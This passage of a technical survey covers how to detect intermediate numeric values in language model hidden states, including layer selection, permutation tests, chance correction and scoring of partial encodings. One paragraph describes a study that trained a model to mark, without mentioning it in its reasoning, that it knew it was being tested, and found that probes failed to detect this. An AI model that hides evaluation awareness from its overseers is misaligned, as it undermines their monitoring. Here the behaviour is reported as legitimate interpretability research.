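3. Choose one site for each type of step, for example layer 71 for the bracket and layer 79 for the product.
4. Read only those sites on the test set, and report that score whatever it is.

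In the example with 32 uninformative layers, the chosen layer may still score 57% on the selection set, but its expected accuracy on the test set is 50%. If there are few problems, the researcher can swap the two sets, repeat the procedure and average the results.

Another remedy is to fix the sites before looking at any results. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space*, which uses J-lens directions to measure how uncertain a model is. In each model they read a single layer about two thirds of the way up, which meant layer 27 in Magistral 1.1, layer 40 in Gemma 4 and layer 42 in Qwen3.5. They chose this depth because earlier work had found the J-lens most useful after the first third of a model and before its last layers. For the J-lens part of their score, they also fixed the position at the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

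Always reading at two thirds of the model's depth is simple and leaves no room for selection, but it would do badly on the running sum. That depth is about layer 67, just before 21 reaches first place and well before 42 does, so a first-place rule would count neither value. A depth that suits a general property like uncertainty may not suit values that appear briefly, one after another.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues used both remedies in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether readouts could predict the symbol from hidden states. For the J-lens, they averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range from earlier work. For the linear probes, they chose each probe's layer using held-out data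 from the model before this training.

None of the methods predicted the symbol reliably. The layers were chosen independently of the test labels, so selection can't have inflated the scores. But the result doesn't show whether the information was missing or the layers were wrong, because the best layer in the original model may not have been the best one after training. The selection data have to be separate from the test data but similar enough that the chosen layer also works well on the test data.

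Using a range of layers is often a reasonable compromise for counting steps. Using ten layers at "=" allows for some variation in which layer encodes the value, and the chance rate in the table is still only 0.1% or 1%.

### Giving wrong values the same search

A researcher who wants to search every site can instead measure the chance rate with *matched control values*, the similar but wrong numbers from the last section. These values shouldn't appear in the prompt or in any valid solution, which rules out 8 and 34, for example, because someone who multiplies out the bracket needs both.

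Each control gets the same search as the correct value, so the best result for 21 at any site is compared with the best result for 23 at any site. Checking 23 only at the site where 21 did best would bias the comparison, because that site was chosen to favour 21.

A simple test with 19 controls takes the highest score that each of the 20 numbers reaches anywhere in the grid, and counts 21 as found only if its maximum beats all the others. If nothing distinguishes 21 from the controls, each number is equally likely to have the highest maximum, so 21 passes 5% of the time. This holds for any number of sites, however they are correlated. Scores work better than ranks because several numbers may each rank first at some site, which produces ties. Scores at different layers also need a common scale, or the layer with the largest scores will determine every comparison.

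#### Permutation tests

Comparing maxima is also the idea behind a standard method in brain imaging, which Nichols and Holmes (2002) explain in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*. It accounts for the number of places searched while making very few assumptions about the data. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* lists the steps, which carry over to the choice of the best layer as follows:

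1. Shuffle the correct labels among the problems, so that any match between a hidden state and its label is a coincidence.
2. Calculate the accuracy at every layer and keep only the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the accuracy that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The real best layer has to beat it.

In the example with 32 independent layers, that threshold is about 60%, so a best layer at 57% is not evidence of an encoding. If the layers are correlated, the threshold falls automatically, because shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between their hidden states, so there is no need to estimate how many independent layers the model has.

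For an any-site count, the researcher shuffles the solutions among the problems, reruns the search and records how many steps it finds. This takes little compute with a lens, because the rankings have already been computed and each shuffle only requires looking up different numbers in them. Probes take far more compute. If each shuffle requires new probes, 1,000 shuffles of a grid with 1,400 sites require 1.4 million probes.

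The shuffled items must be interchangeable. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* warns that consecutive brain scans can be too similar for this, in which case a group study should treat whole people as the interchangeable units. The steps of one solution are also related to each other, so it's safer to move whole solutions between problems, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with their random solutions. The problems should also have results of similar size. If one problem has the steps 21 and 42 and another has 2,100 and 4,200, a readout that reflects only the rough size of a number will score much higher on the real values than on the shuffled ones.

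A permutation test shows whether a count is higher than coincidence would produce, but not how much of the count is coincidence. With 4,401 prompts, a rate of 63.6% would easily pass the test even if coincidence alone produced a rate of 46%.

### Correcting the count

To estimate the real share, let r be the share of steps that pass because of a real signal and c the chance rate, measured with controls. The remaining steps, 1 − r of the total, can still pass by coincidence, and a fraction c of them do. So

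observed = r + (1 − r) × c

Solving for r gives

r = (observed − c) / (1 − c)

In the operator-precedence study, correcting the observed 63.6% for the invented chance rates of 46% and 14% would reduce it to 33% and 58%, respectively. At a chance rate of 63.6%, the corrected score would be zero.

In the last section's made-up example, the top-10 rule detected 75% of correct values and 30% of matched wrong numbers, which gives a corrected share of 64%. The top-100 rule detected 96% and 90%, which gives 60%. The second estimate is much less certain because the correction divides by 1 − c, which is only 0.1 at top-100. With 200 correct values and 200 controls, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points at top-10 and 32 points at top-100. The correction therefore can't give a precise estimate for a loose rule unless the sample is very large.

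The formula also assumes that a step without a real signal passes as often as a control does. If the correct values are rounder or more common than the controls, they pass by coincidence more often, and the corrected count is too high. The corrected count is too low if a real signal for the correct value makes nearby numbers appear too, as when 39 and 41 appeared alongside "forty". Controls that close to the correct value pass partly because the model has the right number, so c is too large and the correction removes steps that the model did encode. Using controls at several distances from the correct value would show whether this is happening. For example, if the correct value is 21 and 22 passes much more often than 27, the signal for 21 is also raising the pass rate of 22.

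## In what partial forms do models hold numbers?

In the character-counting task, the J-lens showed 39, 41 and 43 alongside "forty", so the state may have held only "about forty". That would be a *partial encoding*, which specifies some property of a number but not its exact value. A search for the exact number can miss a partial encoding or wrongly count it as the full value.

Take 42, the second intermediate value in the running sum. A state could hold any one of these properties without the others:

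| Form | What the state fixes | A readout that finds it | A readout that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 42 is positive | Probe with two classes | Lens with a first-place rule |
| Order of magnitude | It lies between 10 and 99 | Probe that classifies exponents | Search for the exact token |
| Noisy position on a scale | It is roughly 38 to 46 | Linear regression on the value or its logarithm | Any readout scored on exact matches |
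| Separate digits | 4 tens and 2 units | One probe per digit | One probe for the whole value |
| Remainder on a circle | It ends in 2 | Circular probe, or a classifier with one class per remainder | Linear regression |

A lens may respond to several of these forms without distinguishing them. Suppose it ranks the numbers from 0 to 99 and the correct intermediate result is 42. If the state encodes only the last digit, the lens raises the ranks of 2, 12, 22, ..., 92, so 42 passes a top-10 rule along with nine wrong numbers. If the state encodes only the rough size, the lens raises the ranks of 38 to 46, and 42 passes again. With 23 as the matched control, both cases look like a clean detection of 42. A researcher needs 52 as a control to catch the first case, because it has the same last digit, and 43 to catch the second, because it is close in size.

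Most of the evidence on these forms concerns numbers in the prompt, like the 17 in the running sum, or numbers the model is about to output, like the 49. These are easier to study because researchers know where to look for them. Researchers know far less about intermediate results like the 21 and the 42.

### Rough size

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied numbers in the prompt. They gave models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and trained a linear regression at the last token of each number to predict the number's logarithm, choosing the layer on separate validation data. For Mistral-7B, the regression had an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of 2.3% on these synthetic questions. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

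At an error of 2.3%, the probe would read 42 as between 41 and 43 about half the time. At 19%, that range is 34 to 50, and the low R² means many of the remaining readings are much further off. The 19% is probably the better guide to ordinary text, because Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% to overfitting to very specific prompts. A probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may lie in different parts of the hidden state, so a single linear probe can't read them all.

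For numbers a model is about to output, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, split the value into two parts. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and read the states at the last token, before it had written any of the next number. This model writes one digit per token, so a first digit of 4 could begin 4.2 or 4,200. One part of the probe predicted the exponent,

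m = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋

and the other predicted the remainder y / 10^m. For 42, the exponent is 1 and the remainder is 4.2.

The probe predicted the exponent correctly over 90% of the time, on series with ranges from ±1 to ±10,000. The model had evidently determined the rough size of most numbers before generating the first digit. But neighbouring values in a series often have the same exponent, so the 90% would be more informative if compared with the accuracy of copying the last value's exponent.

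A test of finer detail used series with values between −1 and 1. The probe predicted the number the model would write with a mean squared error of 0.015, against 0.065 for guessing the series average. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.25. The probe therefore did much better than the average, but it often got even the first decimal place wrong.

Sometimes a probe gives a blurred reading because the model has a range of possible answers rather than one number, and a better probe would still find a range. Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes to predict the spread of the answers that the model would give if sampled repeatedly. On the synthetic series, the probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of the sampled answers.

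### Compressed scales

The spacing researchers find between numbers on the scale can depend on their method. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) applied linear probes to addition problems. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues suspected that the scale was closer to the compressed one people are thought to use, on which 10 and 20 feel further apart than 1,010 and 1,020.

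The researchers used prompts in which the model had to copy a number, and they read the model's state just before it did so. The numbers came in groups around successive powers of ten. The researchers then projected the states onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction in which the states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) is a supervised method that uses the true values to choose its direction.

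Their measure, β, is the factor by which the gap between groups grows from one power of ten to the next. On an evenly spaced scale the gaps are 9, 90, 900 and so on, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale all gaps are equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
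| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA captures the compression, because PLS distorts the spacing to match its targets. But by their own measure, nearly all the PLS values are also well below 10, the value for even spacing. A β of 2 means that position grows roughly as the number to the power 0.3, which is still heavily compressed. Only Mistral's value is compatible with even spacing, and it is very uncertain (a standard deviation of 8.28). The two methods' results therefore differ mainly in how strong the compression is, rather than in whether it exists.

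Both could also be right, since a hidden state can encode two scales at once. For example, one coordinate might hold 10 × log₁₀(x) and another x / 1,000. For 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the first coordinate runs from 0 to 30 and the second from 0.001 to 1. PCA would return almost exactly the logarithmic scale, because the first coordinate varies far more. A linear regression trained on the true values could use only the second. Finding a linear scale with a probe trained on values is therefore weak evidence that the model mainly uses one.

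Some of the compression may come from the length of the numbers rather than their value. Larger numbers usually use more tokens, so the researchers repeated the test with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia, PCA gave a β of 0.53 for the letter strings, almost the same as for the numbers, and put them in nearly the right order. But a single line captured more of the variance for the numbers (31%) than for the letter strings (16%), so length probably isn't the whole explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the PCA line barely ordered the numbers, so its β means little.

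### Digits and circles

A model could also hold each digit separately instead of placing the number on a single scale. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, got this idea from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For example, if the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. If a model added noisy positions on a scale instead, most of its errors should be small.

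To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B single numbers up to 2,000 and trained a *circular probe* for each digit. The probe maps the hidden state to a point in a plane, where the ten digits lie 36° apart on a circle, and the point's angle gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over layers from the third up, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In other bases, the rate was typically no more than 20%, though base 5 did better. The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral, because Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so its input doesn't split those numbers into digits.

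A probe that placed all 2,000 values around one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but the models may still encode a number's rough size. Neighboring values on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so the probe has to be 200 times as precise as a digit probe. An error of 5° would leave a digit unchanged but shift the whole value by about 28. Exact-match scoring would count the shifted value as wrong, even though it is close to the correct one.

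Levy and Geva also edited the digits in Llama. Moving a digit's point halfway around its circle should change the digit by 5, so editing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They asked the model for x + 0 and made the edit at layer 3. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a linear scale worked less than 1% of the time. The digits evidently affect the output, but the many failures mean the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

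#### Why linear regression misses a circle

Suppose a state holds the digit d perfectly, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) with θ = 36° × d. The best prediction of d that linear regression can make from these two coordinates is

4.5 − cos θ − 3.08 sin θ

This gives 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8. All four are wrong after rounding, even though the state determines the digit exactly. This happens because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but lie at opposite ends of a line. Logistic regression is also linear, but it avoids this problem because it gives each digit its own direction and picks the one that best matches the state.

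Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found this pattern in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and used several probes to predict the hundreds digit of the result from the state at "=". Linear regression did badly at every layer, but a circular probe, logistic regression and a small neural network all reached about 92% in the last few layers. If they had used only linear regression, they would have concluded that the digit was missing.

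The same three probes recovered the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time when trained to predict it instead of the model's own output. The researchers had chosen the problems so that the model got this digit wrong in half of them. The probes must therefore have been right on at least 80% of the problems the model got wrong, where the state evidently held information about both the correct digit and the one the model gave.

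A probe that can read both operands might add them itself instead of reading the result from the model. Sun and colleagues found that a neural network probe could already read the digits of both operands at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, but probes could not recover the result until much deeper layers. This makes it less likely that the probes did all the addition, although later layers may also put the operands into a form that is easier to add. The researchers think the probes probably refined partial, noisy information about the result.

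### Helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a scale with several circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they model the state for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The matrix C maps these nine numbers into the model's hidden state. The first is a position on a line. Each pair after it is a point that moves once around a circle as a increases by T. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit.

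A model that represents numbers on circles can add them by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, the number 4 is at 144° and 17 is at 252°. These angles add up to 396°, which is equivalent to 36°, the angle for numbers ending in 1, such as 21. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 14.4° and 61.2°, and their sum, 75.6°, is the angle for 21 itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention mostly in layers 9 to 14 moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token, the multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

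Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal state at that number with a fitted approximation of the state for the right number. At the best layer for each method, inserting the real state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

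The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. So it may leave out structure that models need for other calculations, perhaps including the multiplication in the running sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't identify the exact step that turns two helices into one.

Circles also appear in models other than these three. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) surveys models that have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. It describes wave-like patterns in the starting vectors of most of them and disputes the earlier claim of a linear encoding.

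It's harder to say whether models hold separate digits or a helix. The two accounts describe the same circle for the last digit and differ only slightly for the tens digit. A circle of tens digits puts 42 and 49 at the same point, 144°, while a circle with period 100 puts them at 151° and 176°. With a noisy probe, it would be easy to mistake one circle for the other.

### Approximate size and last digit on separate paths

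Models can also work out different properties of a result separately. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two main paths made up of *features*, components that respond to a recognisable property of the input. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths together gave 95.

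Neither path has to compute the whole number exactly. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only needs to be within 5 of the right answer. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but 95 is still the nearest number ending in 5. An error of 2.3%, as in the synthetic test on Mistral, would be about 2 for a number this size.

Before the paths combine, the model has worked out a good deal about 95, but no state has to hold it as a single value. A search that accepts only the exact number may therefore find nothing until they combine. If the next step of a longer calculation needed only the last digit, the exact number might never appear, though this is speculation.

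The researchers also replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9 in a text where the model was about to complete the year 1995, and the year changed to 1998. The last digit can change while the rest of the number stays the same, which is hard to explain if the model holds the number only as a position on a scale.

### Sign

There is little direct evidence about how models encode sign. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter et al., 2025) reports that eight pretrained models often wrote the right number without the minus sign when subtracting. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B got 96% of the problems with negative answers right if the sign is ignored, but only 5% if it is counted. The researchers also trained linear probes on the last layer of three models to predict whether the answer should be negative. The probes were 100% accurate for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2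 9B, and over 99% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B.

A linear probe can subtract as easily as it can add, so these probes may have computed the sign themselves. Jobanputra and colleagues report no control for this. The Qwen3 and Gemma experiments also used only 90 different problems, each in five wordings, so memorisation could have helped unless the test problems were entirely new.

These results also don't show a *sign-only* encoding, in which the state fixes the sign but not the size. The researchers probed only for the sign, and the models' answers suggest that the state usually held the size too. But without worked examples, Qwen3-8B gave the right size for only 37% of the problems with negative answers. Some of the other problems might be sign-only cases, but the state could have held the right size even when the model gave the wrong one.

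Yuchi and colleagues provide related evidence from questions about which of two numbers is larger, which amounts to asking for the sign of their difference. In seven open-weights models, a linear classifier at the end of the prompt picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time, while the models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, the separate readings of their sizes were too noisy to do better than chance. The classifier was still much more accurate than that in four of the models, so it apparently used more than the difference between two rough sizes.

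Most of the other work avoids negative numbers. Levy and Geva used only natural numbers, and *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* tested subtraction only where the result was positive, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. Piskorz and colleagues included negative values, but their exponent leaves out the sign, which is part of the remainder. Their exponent accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the model had determined the sign.

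### What carries over to intermediate values

Sorted by the kind of number, the evidence becomes sparse where a count of hidden steps needs it most:

| Kind of number | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | Log-magnitudes (Yuchi and colleagues), digits (Levy and Geva), helices of the two operands (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| About to be output as the answer | Exponents (Piskorz and colleagues), compressed scales (AlQuabeh and colleagues), signs (Jobanputra and colleagues), the helix of the sum, the two paths to 95 |
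| About to be output as a written step | Hundreds digits (Sun and colleagues) |
| Neither in the prompt nor output | The 21 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.5, a 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The written steps come from addition-only word problems that Gemma solved in a fixed format, with each step as an equation. Sun and colleagues trained probes on bare additions and applied them to these steps without retraining. The probes still detected, with over 80% accuracy, whether the model was about to write a correct result. So a number's form can stay much the same when the number is a step in a longer solution. But each result was the next thing the model would write, and both operands were in the text.

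The 9 is the intermediate result in the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing "9" and also fed the multiplication, where the context showed that more steps were to come. The model seems to have reused its ordinary machinery for addition, which is a reason to expect the same forms in intermediate values. But this is a single example, and we can't tell from a one-digit result whether the size and the last digit were encoded separately.

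The main things that carry over, then, are the list of forms to look for and the choice of readout for each. Researchers who find no exact 42 should still try a classifier for the last digit and a regression for the rough size before concluding that the step is absent. How much credit to give a partial encoding found this way is a separate decision.

Probe accuracies measured on numbers in the prompt don't carry over to intermediate results. Yuchi and colleagues' probes lost much of their fit when only the notation changed, and moving from a number in the prompt to a hidden result is a larger change. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) draws its hidden states from about 700,000 passages of natural language, on the grounds that this better matches how people would use such probes to monitor a model's reasoning. This variety should help, but the probes still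 need to be tested on intermediate values.

A researcher could train the probes on states at the "=" of simple additions, where the model is about to write the result, and then apply them to the running sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If a last-digit probe outputs 1 in the middle layers, and outputs 2 when the 17 is changed to 18, the state there tracks the last digit of the bracket. To show that the state also holds the bracket's size, the researcher would have to change the 17 to 27, which keeps the last digit at 1, and check whether the size probe's output moves from about 21 to about 31.

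## How much credit should a sign, a magnitude or a near miss earn?

A researcher who finds a partial encoding still has to decide how to count it. Suppose a search for the 42 in the running sum can return one of five readouts: 42, 41, 40, 400 or −42. Only the first is correct, but the other four are wrong in different ways. There are four main ways to score them:

- *Exact match* gives 1 to the correct value and 0 to everything else.
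- A *tolerance* gives 1 to any readout close enough to the correct value, here within 5%.
- *Component scoring* marks several properties separately. Here the sign, the number of digits and the digits themselves are worth a third each.
- *Bit scoring* gives credit for the uncertainty that the readout removes.

The credit in bits is

log₂( p(42 | readout) / p(42) )

The credit depends on how reliable the decoder is. Suppose every integer from −999 to 999 is equally likely beforehand, so p(42) is 1/1,999 and a readout that identified 42 with certainty would earn 11 bits. Suppose also that, on other problems, the decoder is exactly right 50% of the time and gives the right magnitude with the wrong sign 20% of the time. It is one too high or one too low 5% of the time each, and two too high or two too low 2% of the time each. In the remaining 16% of cases, it outputs some other number at random.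 A readout of −42 then means there is a 20% chance that the true value is 42, which earns log₂(0.2 × 1,999), or 8.6 bits.

| Readout | Exact match | Within 5% | Components | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 41 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 5.3 |
| −42 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 8.6 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −2.6 |

The ranking depends on the scoring rule. With a 5% tolerance, −42 scores as badly as 400. With component scoring, −42 beats 400 but loses to 41 and 40. With bits, it beats all three, because this decoder gets only the sign wrong in 20% of cases, so a readout of −42 leaves 42 as a strong possibility. If that rate were 1%, −42 would earn 4.3 bits and fall behind 40. Credit in bits can be negative, as with pointwise V-information, and it is negative for 400.

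Bits therefore measure information rather than closeness. A decoder whose output was always one too high would never match exactly but would still score the full 11 bits every time, because a readout of 43 would always mean 42.

Component scores have a different weakness, because digits can match even when the value is far off. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models handle numbers, gives an example in which the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321. Eight of the 13 digits match, for a score of 0.62, although the model's answer is about 74 times too small. Close values can also have no matching digits, as with 299 and 300.

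Component scores are more useful for diagnosing errors than for adding up into a single total. Yang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o added long integers, its answers had nearly the right length but many wrong digits. When it picked the larger of two long decimals, the main problem was the length of its answers. They reported exact matches, matching digits and length errors separately, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) still does.

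### Setting a tolerance

The 5% tolerance comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), which accepts an answer a if

|a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05

for any accepted value e. For 42, the largest allowed error is 2.1, so 40 passes and 39 fails. For 4,200 it is 210, and for 4 it is only 0.2, so an integer readout has to be exactly right. The formula doesn't work if the correct value is zero, in which case the rule accepts anything within 0.05 of it.

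The same rule lists several accepted values where the sign is a matter of convention, and reference solutions need to do the same. If a shop loses $42, one solver may write a profit of −42 and another a loss of 42, and a model that holds either number has the step right.

*WirelessBench* (2026), a test of wireless engineering, gives credit in tiers because exact match penalizes a small rounding error as much as an answer of the wrong order of magnitude. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, sets the allowed range question by question and does not treat identifiers and codes as numeric. That distinction matters for hidden steps because some intermediate values are numbers that serve as names. For example, if a problem asks for the element with atomic number 42 (molybdenum), a model that holds 41 has the number of a different element, niobium.

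Changing only the tolerance can change an evaluation's conclusions. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a judge model graded answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked second with exact scoring, fourth with a tolerance of 0.1% and seventh with a tolerance of 1%.

Verbalizers produce text, so researchers often grade them by judgement, as with the Strict and Lax grades described earlier. Such grading doesn't always give partial credit for near misses. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4, but its instructions assign 0 to a different value of the same type, so a near miss such as 41 would probably earn nothing.

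### What a decoder earns without reading anything

Partial credit is easier to get by chance. Take integers spread evenly from 1 to 999. Of these, 9 have one digit, 90 have two and 900 have three, so always answering "three digits" is right 90% of the time. The information in the digit count is

0.901 × log₂(1/0.901) + 0.090 × log₂(1/0.090) + 0.009 × log₂(1/0.009) ≈ 0.5 bits

out of the 10 bits needed to identify the number. The average hides a big difference between cases. Learning that 421 has three digits removes only 0.15 bits of uncertainty, while learning that 42 has two removes 3.5 bits.

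For values spread evenly from −999 to 999, the sign carries about 1 of the 11 bits of information, and guessing gets it right half the time. In many school problems every intermediate value is positive, so the sign carries no information and answering "positive" is always right.

On values from −999 to 999, a decoder that ignores the hidden state and always answers 555 gets the sign right 50% of the time, the number of digits right 90% of the time and each digit right 10% of the time. With equal weights, its component score is 50%. Using this score as c, the correction for chance introduced earlier, (observed − c) / (1 − c), lowers the score for 41 from 0.83 to 0.67, for −42 from 0.67 to 0.33 and for 400 from 0.33 to −0.33.

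Numbers in real text aren't evenly spread, so the baseline has to come from the data. A common measure is *exponent accuracy*, which *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction* (2020) defines as the share of predictions ŷ for which

⌊log₁₀ ŷ⌋ = ⌊log₁₀ y⌋

Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, used it to test models that fill in a missing number in a sentence. A constant guess was right 49.5% of the time on scientific articles and at most 24.2% of the time on financial news. Their best models scored 81.3% on the articles and 74.6% on the news, but correcting for constant guessing changes these scores to 63% and 66%, which reverses their order.

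Single digits also have uneven baselines. Thawani and colleagues note that the first digits of naturally occurring numbers tend to be small, a pattern called Benford's law. Under that law, always guessing 1 for the first digit is right 30% of the time, compared with 11% if all nine digits were equally likely.

Exponent accuracy also changes abruptly at powers of ten. It rejects 99 as a readout of 101 but accepts 999 as a readout of 100. The 2020 paper therefore also reports the average of |log₁₀ y − log₁₀ ŷ|, which is 0.009 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. Neither measure can score −42, which has no real logarithm.

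How much credit a number's size deserves depends on how uncertain the size was. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), which is about training human forecasters, recommends scoring by order of magnitude when it isn't obvious, as with the number of stars in the Milky Way. If a step's value is equally likely to have any length from two to ten digits, the length carries 3.2 bits, about six times as much as the length of an integer drawn uniformly from 1 to 999.

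### Why a high correlation doesn't mean exact recovery

Researchers often score a regression probe by its R², or share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average true value. An R² of 0.99 sounds almost perfect. But integers spread evenly from 0 to 999 have a variance of about 83,333, and 1% of that is 833, so the errors have a standard deviation of √833, or 29. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the exact integer only when the error is below 0.5, which happens 1.4% of the time.

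| R² | Standard deviation of the errors | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 9.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.9999 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 | 42% |
| 0.999999 | 0.29 | 92% |

A probe with an R² of 0.99 shows that the state holds the number's rough size but can't show that it holds 42 rather than 41 or even 60.

#### Four scores for the same probes

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, the 2024 study from the last section, scored the same probes in four ways. The researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number in the problem and of the model's answer.

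One of their measures was *approximate accuracy*, the share of numbers x that the probe recovers to within 1%:

|2^ŷ − x| < 0.01x

where ŷ is the predicted logarithm. Yuchi and colleagues later reused this definition. It is a strict rule for small numbers and a loose one for large ones. A probe reading 42 must be within 0.42, which is stricter than rounding to the nearest integer, but for 5,000,000,000 the rule accepts a band 100 million wide.

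| Measure | Result in the 2024 study | What it would suggest by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Very high at every layer | The models encode the values of numbers |
| R² | Very high at every layer | The same, with little error |
| Mean squared error in log₂ | Lowest in the middle layers of the LLaMA-2 models | Precision rises, then falls |
| Approximate accuracy | Below 50% at every layer | The probes usually can't recover the precise value |

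The study reports that the values are linearly encoded and that linear probes can't reconstruct them precisely. Someone who read only the first two rows could easily miss the second conclusion.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks because the dataset contains equal shares of numbers of nine lengths. On a log₂ scale, differences between lengths account for a variance of about 73.6, and differences among numbers of the same length add only 0.7. A probe that read only the number of digits would therefore reach an R² of 0.99, with an approximate accuracy of about 1%. The study's first-layer probes were similar, giving nearly the same prediction for numbers of the same length. Probes in the middle layers did far better, but R² can barely increase to reflect the improvement.

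The measures also diverged when the researchers looked for the value so far after each token of an eight-digit number, such as 12 after the second digit of 12345678 and 123 after the third. Approximate accuracy fell markedly as the number grew, while correlation, R² and squared error stayed stable, possibly because a few large errors dominate the squared error, so it hardly changes when typical errors grow from half a percent to two percent.

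In a later test, the researchers pushed the hidden states towards larger numbers and counted a success whenever the model's answer increased by any amount, which happened in up to 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, an answer of 12515 instead of 6455 counted as a success. This shows that pushing in this direction affects the output, but not that it controls the exact value.

#### What later probes found

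Later work suggests that the linear probe caused much of the imprecision. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* scored regression probes by exact match, after rounding their output to the nearest integer. A probe designed for wave-like patterns recovered numbers it hadn't seen in training almost perfectly from the starting vectors of most models. It scored zero on random and shuffled vectors, so the probe alone didn't account for the accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extended this to hidden states in ordinary text, with exact accuracy above 90% in most cases.

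These two results are for numbers from 0 to 999 that appear in the text. The 2024 study included numbers of up to ten digits, so the two results don't directly contradict it.

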